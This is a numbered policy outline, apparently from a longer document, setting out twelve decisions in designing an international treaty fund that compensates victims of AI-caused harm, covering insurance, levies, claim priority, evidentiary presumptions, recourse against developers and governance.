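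### The decisions in order

1. Find out which losses courts, insurers and national schemes leave unpaid. If they are all small and traceable, give foreign victims a direct claim against the insurer and stop there.
2. Define the harm. Settle whether lost data, lost income and crimes committed with AI count, and make the fund prove any exclusion for war or military use.
3. Choose who pays first, how much insurance they must carry, and whether their liability has a cap. Say what removes the cap.
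4. Decide what happens when the first payer is bankrupt or unknown, including which country, if any, then counts as home.
5. Choose the basis of the levy, the period it covers, the exemption for small companies and the treatment of AI bundled with other products. Charge for sales in member states if a large producer may stay out.
6. Decide how much money to hold in cash, how much in bank guarantees, and how much the fund may borrow against later levies.
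7. Set the ceiling, with a rule that raises it without a new treaty.
8. Decide who gets paid first when money runs short. Fix the share reserved for victims abroad and the guarantee that a home state must give to remove it.
9. Write the rules on proof: how long developers keep logs, what the fund presumes if logs are missing, and when it pays everyone affected a fixed sum.
10. Give the fund recourse against careless developers, adapters and deployers, with a time limit that starts when it identifies them.
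11. Decide who votes on levies, who declares an incident and which court hears appeals. Keep governments out of decisions about their own companies.
12. Set entry conditions that the treaty can meet without any one country. Require notice from members that leave, and keep the fund open until a court has decided the last claim.
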